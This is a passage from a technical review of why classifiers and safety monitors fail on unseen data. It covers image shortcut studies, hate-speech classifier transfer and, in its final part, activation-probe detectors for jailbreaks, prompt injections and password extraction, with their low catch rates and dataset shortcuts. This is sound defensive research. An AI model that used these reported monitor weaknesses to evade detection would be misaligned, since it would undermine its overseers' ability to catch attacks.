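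CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, is the dataset closest to a real monitor. The shortcut is any mention of one of eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion). Toxic comments mention these more often than non-toxic ones, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Perspective's higher score for "As a Black woman" than for "French man" looks like the same problem. Kirichenko and colleagues divided the comments into 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity, and reported the lowest accuracy on any group.

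The gain of 14.5 points on CivilComments is harder to interpret than the gain on Waterbirds. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore have a mean accuracy of 88.7%, slightly above that of the refitted one. Because the refitting set balances toxic and non-toxic comments as well as identities, some of the gain may come from flagging more comments overall rather than from ignoring identity words.

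Last-layer retraining keeps the same features and replaces one linear layer with another fitted to different data. When this corrects a failure on new data, it is good evidence that such failures need not come from the features or the classifier's capacity.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then tested whether special training methods produce better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, gave 90.6%. Refitting the last layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. After refitting, no special method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points on any of their datasets, so the methods' benefit came almost entirely from better weighting of the features in the last layer.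 Architecture and pretraining mattered much more, and a stronger pretrained network reached 97% on Waterbirds after refitting. Refitting can only use what the features contain, so the pretrained model still limits the accuracy it can reach.

Refitting the classifier can recover only so much. Kirichenko and colleagues revisited the images that stack a digit on top of another picture, using a version in which the digit always predicted the label. When the other picture was a second digit or an item of clothing, a linear classifier could still identify that picture from the features of networks with 0% worst-group accuracy. When it was a car or truck, the features lacked much of that information. In another test, refitting only the classifier on top of an ImageNet network, using images without their usual textures, raised the network's reliance on shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training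 the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining requires networks to learn both features, but LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that no theory yet explains why they would. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the method's success to reduced reliance on a separate group of neurons that carries the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show a similar split.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

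Developers often fine-tune the whole network instead of fitting a classifier on frozen features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two on image datasets with ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs.

| Method | Mean accuracy in-distribution | Mean accuracy out-of-distribution |
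|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear classifier first, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism feature distortion. Fine-tuning starts with a random classifier on top of good features, and gradient descent adjusts both at once. These updates change the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The classifier adapts to the changed features, but inputs unlike the training data still produce features closer to the original ones.

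In a made-up example with two inputs, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), and x₂ is 0 in all of the training data. A linear classifier trained on the frozen feature learns to multiply by 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0 changes both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁ until their product is 2. With very small steps, they end at 1.25 and 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training example can change it, so when x₁ = 0 the output is 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Fitting the linear classifier first avoids this because fine-tuning then starts with a multiplier of 2 and no training error, so the features don't change.

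In the idealised theory, some feature directions do not move at all during fine-tuning, but the effect is less clear-cut in real networks. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images only about 13% further than those of out-of-distribution images. Fitting the linear classifier before fine-tuning cut both movements by more than 90%, and accuracy improved as the theory predicts. Even with the best stopping point chosen using out-of-distribution data, fine-tuning alone reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the linear classifier.

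Fine-tuning does worse than a linear classifier only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning scored 71% out-of-distribution on the same animal dataset, against 66% for the linear classifier. It also scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%, on new images collected in nearly the same way as the training set. These are all image classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to text, but the same trade-off could well arise between activation probes and fine-tuned detectors. The section on reward models discusses this further.

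### When larger models do worse on rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) ran one of the cleaner tests of classifier capacity in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen network, expanded its output into m random nonlinear features, and fitted a linear classifier on those. Raising m from 1 to 10,000 increases capacity without changing the underlying representation. They weighted the training examples so that each group counted equally.

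Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, when m = 90. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower. On CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues widened the whole network, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60%.

One paper proposes that a model able to fit every training example tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest. In its synthetic data, a model relying on the shortcut would have to memorise the 300 of 3,000 examples that contradict it. The true signal is noisy, and by my calculation the best rule based on it would misclassify about 16% of examples, or 476, leaving more to memorise.

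Memorising the 300 exceptions to the shortcut takes less capacity than memorising the 476 exceptions to the true rule. A small model can't memorise either set, and because the weighting heavily penalises errors on rare groups, it has to use the true signal.

In the synthetic experiments, larger models did worse on rare groups only when the shortcut held for a large enough majority and was less noisy than the true signal. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. They also did better on the real datasets after data from the bigger groups was discarded until all groups were the same size. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data.

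The result also depends on the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size when they trained without it. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and found that larger models never did worse on rare groups. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while larger models trained from scratch did about as well as smaller ones.

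The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because "larger" can mean two different changes. A larger pretrained network usually supplies better features, while a wider classifier on a frozen network adds only capacity. When Pham and colleagues repeated the wider-classifier experiment on Waterbirds without weighting, worst-group error fell at first and then levelled off at around 50%. This result doesn't support using a bigger classifier, because Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group error of 26.6% from a small one with weighting.

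LaBonte and colleagues later found that scaling up pretrained models generally helps the worst group, but only if the classes are suitably balanced. On CivilComments, showing the model toxic comments more often, or giving them more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the model memorised the few examples it kept seeing. Discarding some of the non-toxic comments and repeating the toxic ones less often worked better. *AGRO* (2022) reports that on MultiNLI, larger and better pretrained models raised average and worst-group accuracy together, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

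### Three failures and how to tell them apart

A drop in accuracy on new data can mean that the features lack the signal, that the classifier gives more weight to a shortcut, or that the new data encode the signal differently. A developer with some labelled examples from the new source can tell these cases apart by freezing the features and fitting new classifiers of the same type.

| Failure | Classifier fitted on new data alone | One classifier fitted on balanced old and new data | Remedy |
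|---|---|---|---|
| Signal absent | Fails | Fails | Change the representation |
| Signal outweighed by a shortcut | Works | Works | Refit on balanced data |
| Signal encoded differently | Works | Fails on one source or both | Find features that encode it consistently, or add capacity and train on both sources |

Features can lack the signal a monitor needs. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same word counts, so no classifier that sees only those counts can tell them apart, whatever its capacity. A linear classifier's failure is weaker evidence that the signal is missing, because the features might contain it in a form, such as XOR, that only a nonlinear classifier can use. The developer should try an MLP before replacing the features.

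When a shortcut outweighs the signal, λ in the Ben-David bound is small, because a classifier that works on both sources exists but training produced a different one. Waterbirds is the clearest example. Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that more capacity is a poor remedy, and new features may be unnecessary if the classifier is refitted on balanced data. Those data must remove the correlation between the shortcut and the label, so the developer needs some idea of what the shortcut is. If the new data contain another shortcut, the refitted classifier may appear to work for the wrong reason.

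If the encoding differs, each source has a good classifier but no classifier of the current type works on both, so λ is large. In Zhao and colleagues' number line example, adding a second threshold solves the problem as long as the training data include labelled target inputs. After their alignment step, no amount of capacity would help, because identical feature values need opposite labels. Fine-tuning can also make the encodings differ by moving the features of some inputs more than others. The developer can then go back to the frozen model or fit the linear classifier before fine-tuning.

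## Hate-speech classifiers: word and character features against larger models

Hate speech is a good test of these ideas on text because researchers have published many labelled datasets and many kinds of classifier for nominally the same task. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech models from four earlier papers and concluded that architecture matters less than the type of data and the labelling criteria. In their tests, neither the choice between character and word features nor the complexity of the model made much difference.

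### Four classifiers on four datasets

Four of the architectures output a yes-or-no label. Two of them, a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and an MLP, use counts of character n-grams, which are sequences of one to five characters. The other two are neural networks that process words in order. The LSTM learns its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) from scratch, while the CNN+GRU starts from vectors pretrained on news articles.

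One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. The other three contain tweets and are known by their first authors' names. Davidson separates hate speech (1,430 tweets) from offensive language (19,190) and ordinary tweets (4,163), but Gröndahl and colleagues counted the offensive tweets as non-hateful. Waseem covers racism and sexism, and Zhang covers hatred of refugees and Muslims.

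The scores are macro-averaged F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged items that really are hateful. Macro-averaging computes F1 for the hateful and non-hateful classes separately and takes the mean. These are the scores when the training and test data come from the same dataset:

| Model | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
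| Logistic regression, characters | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MLP, characters | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CNN+GRU, words | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, words | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The logistic regression averages 0.79 and the CNN+GRU 0.80. On Zhang, the smallest dataset, both character models beat both word models. Scores were far lower when Gröndahl and colleagues tested each model on the other datasets (scores on the training dataset are in brackets):

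| Model | Trained on | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| MLP, characters | Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Davidson | 0.11 | (0.70) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Waseem | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.83) | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Zhang | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | (0.81) |
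| LSTM, words | Waseem | 0.23 | 0.33 | (0.78) | 0.47 |

The two models trained on Wikipedia are the cleanest test of capacity because they use the same kind of features and the same data. On the three unseen datasets, the MLP's scores are within 0.01 of the logistic regression's. Of the two models trained on Waseem, the CNN+GRU does better on Waseem but worse on every other dataset.

The evidence on features is much weaker. The second table has no character model trained on tweets and no word model trained on Wikipedia, so it can't show which kind of feature transfers better. The conclusion that characters and words do equally well is therefore based only on in-distribution tests.

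F1 also depends on the threshold. If the Wikipedia test set has the same balance as the full dataset, a classifier that flagged every comment would score about 0.11, and one that flagged nothing would score 0.47. The CNN+GRU models score between 0.11 and 0.14 on this test set, which is only possible if they flagged more than four fifths of the ordinary comments. A different threshold might have recovered some of the lost F1.

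Gröndahl and colleagues also ran the models on Davidson's offensive but non-hateful tweets, and most of the models classified the majority as hateful. The CNN+GRU trained on Zhang classified 89% as non-hateful, but its vocabulary was so small that it didn't recognise over 40% of the words in an average tweet. It replaced each of these words with the same "unknown word" marker, which it had learned to associate with non-hateful text. Character n-grams largely avoid this problem because an unfamiliar word still contains familiar character sequences. The character models also held up better against attempts to evade detection.

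### Why character networks can do worse than character counts

Other studies disagree about character features. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed three that compared convolutional networks that took characters, words or both as input. The character network did best in one study and the combined network in another. In the third, the word and combined networks both beat the character network.

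Yin and Zubiaga suggest that the character networks overfitted. The word networks started with pretrained word vectors, but the character networks had to learn their vectors from small sets of labelled posts. A network that learns which letter sequences matter from the hate labels alone can easily memorise spellings that happen to occur in hateful training posts. Logistic regression on character n-grams learns only the weights of fixed features, which would explain why it has matched much more elaborate networks in several studies.

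*Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter* (Lee, Yoon and Jung, 2018) reports the kind of interaction this explanation predicts. Character features improved support vector machines and random forests, two standard classifiers for fixed features, but significantly reduced the accuracy of convolutional and recurrent networks. Character features didn't help logistic regression, however, even though the best logistic regression model matched the best convolutional network on F1.

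Yin and Zubiaga also point out that models with fewer parameters are less likely to overfit, but that can't be the whole explanation. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Character-level HyperNetworks for Hate Speech Detection*, built two character networks with only tens of thousands of parameters. On posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, the networks had F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.60 for the hateful class, while ALBERT, a pretrained language model with 18 million parameters, scored 0.71.

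The character networks improved to 0.70 and 0.73, and ALBERT to 0.79, when Wullach and colleagues added two million synthetic posts written by GPT-2, a language model they had fine-tuned on the original training data. In tests on new datasets, again with synthetic posts added to the training data, one of the character networks had or tied for the best score on four of eight dataset pairs. Character networks can therefore generalize fairly well if they have enough data. But GPT-2 had learned from a large body of text, so the synthetic posts probably gave the small networks some of the benefit of pretraining.

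### What pretrained models changed

In a preliminary test by Gröndahl and colleagues, an early pretraining method scored below the older models on all three Twitter datasets. BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters pretrained on books and Wikipedia, seemed to transfer somewhat better. Yin and Zubiaga cite an experiment in which fine-tuned BERT lost 2 to 30 points of macro F1 on new datasets. The word networks in the table above lost 19 to 55 points when moved from one set of tweets to another, though the datasets were not all the same.

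Simple baselines are nearly as accurate as much larger models when the training and test data come from the same dataset. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), a classifier using weighted word counts reached 89.7% accuracy on Stormfront, compared with 93.2% for gpt-oss-20b, a large language model from OpenAI.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) also tested on new datasets, though its simplest fine-tuned baseline was BERT rather than an n-gram classifier. It compared fine-tuning a large language model on labelled posts with asking the model ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether the post targets a protected group, contains a slur, or endorses the hateful language it quotes. A decision tree then predicted the label from the ten answers alone. Each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the training data, which limited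 the tree to 100 leaves.

The table gives AUROC for BERT and for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

| Training dataset | System | Same dataset | Mean of four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.869 | 0.742 |
| | Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| | Gemma's answers, decision tree | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.688 |
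| | Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| | Gemma's answers, decision tree | 0.848 | 0.871 |
| Stormfront | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| | Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.937 | 0.872 |
| | Gemma's answers, decision tree | 0.890 | 0.862 |

Fine-tuned Gemma beats BERT by 0.05 to 0.09 on the training dataset and by 0.15 to 0.21 on the other datasets. So the finding that architecture matters little does not hold for large pretrained models on new data.

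The decision tree is less accurate than fine-tuned Gemma on the training dataset but about as good on other datasets. Across all eight language models and three training datasets, it beat the fine-tuned model on new data in 8 of 24 comparisons. Its scores sometimes rise on new datasets, but this is weak evidence of robustness because some of the test sets are easier. Gemma fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech also scored higher on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test classifiers, than on Measuring Hate Speech itself (0.964 against 0.914).

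### Better features or more trained parameters

Gemma is about a hundred times larger than BERT, but Girón and colleagues trained far fewer parameters for it. They updated all of BERT's weights, whereas for Gemma they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The decision tree has even less capacity, and it beats BERT on new data in all three cases. The gains over BERT are therefore hard to attribute to the number of trained parameters.

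The trees also allow a comparison of features using the same type of classifier. With HateXplain as training data, the tree's mean AUROC on other datasets was 0.569 when Llama 3.2 1B answered the questions and 0.901 when Mistral Small 24B did. Nobody trained an MLP on the same answers, so there is no matching test of capacity. A more complex classifier would have had little information to use, because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations.

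Some of the fine-tuning results look unreliable. DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.149 on HateXplain's own test set, far worse than guessing, and Mistral Small fell from 0.924 on HateXplain to 0.658 elsewhere. Comparisons with these runs make the decision tree look better than it probably is.

Embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers, provide a second test. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) covers hate expressed indirectly, for example through sarcasm or coded language. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues placed a two-layer MLP on top of NV-Embed, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, and trained either the MLP alone or both models together. All systems in this table were trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the scores are macro F1 on a 100-point scale.

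| System | Same dataset | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN, an earlier system based on BERT | 78.6 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

All four models scored within 3 points of each other on the training dataset but up to 22 points apart on ToxiGen. The most useful comparison is between fine-tuned Llama and frozen NV-Embed, which are similar in size and use the same kind of MLP. Llama had billions more trainable parameters, but frozen NV-Embed scored 11–13 points higher on new datasets, so better pretrained features are the most likely explanation. NV-Embed's advantage depends on the training data, however. When Cheremetiev and colleagues trained on SBIC instead, frozen NV-Embed's lead over LAHN on new datasets shrank from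 9–14 points to 2–9 points.

Fine-tuning NV-Embed added another 4 to 8 points on new datasets. In Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning often did worse than a linear classifier on frozen features. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which may have limited the damage to the pretrained features. As with any fine-tuning, the gain can't be attributed to features or capacity alone.

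### Datasets that define hate differently

The training labels can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) used the same BERT model and changed only its training data. They tested transfer between Davidson, HateXplain and HatEval, a set of tweets labelled for hatred of women and immigrants. Mean AUROC on the new dataset was 0.672 with no adaptation. Fine-tuning BERT on its own labels for the new posts lowered this to 0.647. Fine-tuning it on new posts that Llama 3 8B had labelled with high confidence raised it to 0.861, and using 2,000 human labels raised it to 0.891. BERT therefore had enough capacity to do well on these datasets.

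The result is less impressive on HatEval's official test set, where BERT scored only 0.657 and 0.683, depending on the dataset it started from, even with Llama's labels and 2,000 human ones. Llama's predictions scored 0.763. These public datasets may also have been in Llama's pretraining data.

Labels from the new dataset are so valuable partly because datasets disagree about what counts as hate. Yin and Zubiaga compared the annotation guidelines. Using a sexist or racial slur is one criterion for hate in Waseem's guidelines, while in Davidson's an offensive word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. HatEval covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so an attack on disabled people could be hateful under Davidson's guidelines but not under HatEval's. Yin and Zubiaga describe the results as "essentially different tasks".

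Researchers add further differences when they reduce several labels to two. Davidson's offensive tweets are an example:

| Study | Treatment of offensive tweets | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Counted as non-hateful | 6% |
| Wullach and colleagues | Removed | 24% |
| Shubeli and colleagues | Hateful if at least one annotator said so, otherwise removed | 53% |

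Scores on "Davidson" from these three papers are therefore not comparable. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that the last version is closer to a test of offensive-language detection.

Suppose the old and new definitions of hate speech give different labels to 10% of the posts in a new dataset. A classifier that had learned the old definition perfectly would get those 10% wrong under the new one. As in Zhao and colleagues' example of aligned features, identical inputs need opposite labels, so more capacity can't help. Better features can't help either, because here the texts themselves are identical. The developer has to supply the new definition through labelled examples or written instructions to a language model.

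This share is hard to estimate in practice, but the disagreement can be substantial. Shubeli and colleagues found that Llama's confident labels differed from human labels for 7% of posts in Davidson, 24% in HatEval and 35% in HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of the differences were posts that Llama labeled hateful and human annotators did not. Random mistakes would be less one-sided, so Llama was probably applying a broader definition of hate speech.

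Annotators also disagree when they share a definition. *Digital Guardians* (2025) rechecked 1,592 German newspaper comments against the dataset's own guidelines and changed 201 labels. A classifier that matched the corrected labels perfectly would be only 87.4% accurate on the original ones. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators relabelled HateXplain posts using the United Nations definition of hate speech. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, lower than for the study's two other tasks, on people's stances and sentiments.

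## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they never saw

Hate-speech datasets use different definitions of hateful. Prompt-attack datasets have a further problem because many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin measured how much this inflates the reported performance of activation probes.

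Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" covers requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. Six datasets contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts, and six contain both. Fomin merged the remaining dataset, which has 114 prompts, into a similar one.

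The main detector is a logistic regression on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Its input is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the user's message, a list of 4,096 numbers. Fomin also trained an MLP with 512 hidden units, apparently on the same hidden states, and a logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained without labels to convert each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Researchers hope each of these numbers, called features, corresponds to one concept a person could name. The SAE for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at any token.

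### The drop on unseen datasets

The logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. It therefore ranked a random harmless prompt above a random attack 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time when the test dataset was left out of training.

The size of the drop depended on the dataset. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when Fomin held out the whole dataset. On another dataset, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

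Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another, and a developer needs labelled examples from a source to find the right one for it. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2 had the same problem as MTK, flagging 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%.

Fomin's probe also did poorly at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks and 20.5% of injections hidden in outside text, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% and 37.3%. The probe caught 45.8% of direct requests for harmful content, compared with 36.7% for Prompt Guard 2.

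### Logistic regression against an MLP

The table shows accuracy on each dataset when Fomin left it out of training. Accuracy is the share of prompts the detector caught in attack datasets and the share it passed in harmless ones.

| Held-out dataset | Prompts | Malicious | Logistic regression | MLP | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 26.1% |
| deepset | 546 | 37% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
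| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| safeguard | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 100% | 42.8% | 44.8% | 36.2% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% | 45.8% | 58.4% |
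| Mosscap | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% | 84.4% | 65.2% |
| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% | 45.6% | 41.9% |
| 10k prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Enron | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Weighted average | | | 81.8% | 80.1% | 74.5% |
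| Pooled AUROC | | | 0.912 | 0.841 | 0.838 |

The MLP does better than logistic regression on 11 datasets, ties on two and does worse on four. But its weighted accuracy is 1.7 points lower because of LLMail, a set of emails containing injected instructions. Without LLMail, the MLP would be ahead by about 0.7 points.

The gap in AUROC is much larger, but it is hard to interpret. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 tests, and each test used a separately trained classifier. Because many datasets contain only one class, about 98% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare an attack scored by one classifier with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the classifier trained without BIPIA tends to give lower scores than the one trained without Enron, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks prompts well. This could lower an MLP's AUROC more, since its random starting weights add variation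 between runs. The confidence intervals are very narrow (0.839 to 0.843 for the MLP), but they reflect the number of prompts, not the number of datasets. There were only 17 datasets, and one was enough to reverse the accuracy ranking.

Another change of classifier hurt performance more. Fomin tried a method that learns no weights and compares a prompt's distance from the average attack with its distance from the average harmless prompt. On the same hidden states, its weighted accuracy was 76.0%. It did better than logistic regression on most of the harmless datasets but caught only 34.0% of the attacks in LLMail.

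### Changing the features

With logistic regression as the classifier throughout, the choice of base model made a large difference on held-out datasets and almost none in cross-validation.

| Base model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

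Model size doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.910. Results on individual datasets also varied widely. InjecAgent's attacks hide instructions in the output of software tools, and the probe caught 98.9% of them on Llama-3.1-8B but none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

Accuracy also depended on the layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, weighted accuracy rose from 71.6% at layer 19 to 82.3% at layer 27, a much bigger change than switching to an MLP made. However, BIPIA and LLMail account for more than nine tenths of the increase. Both consist of instructions planted in other text, so later layers seem to represent such instructions in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

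Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared representations that differ more from each other. They trained on 694 prompts and tested on a mix of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca, neither of which was in the training data. Some detectors counted words and word pairs, while another used frozen embeddings from BGE, a small pretrained model.

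| Features and classifier | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, new datasets | TPR at 1% FPR, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.896 | 0.673 | 11.1% |
| Word counts and attack-phrase flags, logistic regression | 0.920 | 0.739 | 11.0% |
| Frozen BGE embeddings, logistic regression | 0.933 | 0.828 | 18.7% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.986 | 0.854 | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.868 | 43.6% |

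With the same type of classifier, replacing word counts with embeddings raised AUROC by 0.04 on the original sources and by 0.155 on the new datasets. Fine-tuned models did slightly better than the embedding classifiers on AUROC and much better at a strict threshold, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

The ranking changed on another test set, in which the harmless prompts deliberately contained words such as "ignore". Plain word counts had the best macro-F1 there, about 0.81, and an AUROC of 0.923. Adding the attack-phrase flags lowered that AUROC to 0.778, although the flags had helped on HarmBench and Alpaca.

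### Evidence that probes recognise the dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the hidden states and 96.6% using SAE features, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that any probe does.

To look for actual use, Fomin compared the weights of classifiers trained with and without each dataset. If w_j is the weight on SAE feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's coefficient retention is

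r_j = minᵢ w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03, even if its weight is stable when any other dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

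Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so a simple check of firing rates would have missed them. However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. A feature that responds to malicious tool output could be sound and still lose most of its weight when InjecAgent, the only dataset with such attacks, is left out.

Fomin's projection test doesn't depend on individual features. Let U hold the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset. Removing them turns each hidden state h into

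h′ = h − UUᵀh.

Removing these directions lowered the score on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. If the directions carried only dataset identity, removing them should have raised the score. The changes on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

The 16 directions also contain 9.2% of the squared length of the safety classifier's weight vector, compared with about 0.4% (16/4,096) expected by chance. Dataset identity and harmfulness therefore partly share the same directions, so deleting one damages the other.

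### Why the remedies did not work

Removing the 14 identified Llama shortcuts lowered the mean AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Many other features carry similar information, so the classifier can make nearly the same decisions without these 14. For this reason, Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies from domain generalization, the study of classifiers that must work on sources missing from their training data.

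| Remedy | Change in held-out score, points |
|---|---|
| Train features that hide the dataset from an adversary | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Zero the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

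Zhao and colleagues' argument against aligning features, covered earlier, suggests why. It applies here in its most extreme form because Enron is entirely harmless and AdvBench entirely harmful. If a method made the two datasets' features indistinguishable, any classifier's error rates on them would add up to 100%.

Reweighting is limited in a different way, since it can't add kinds of examples that the data lack. Kirichenko and colleagues could refit a classifier on balanced data because they had some examples of every combination of bird and background. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label, so reweighting can't balance the labels within them. The Enron dataset, for example, has no malicious emails.

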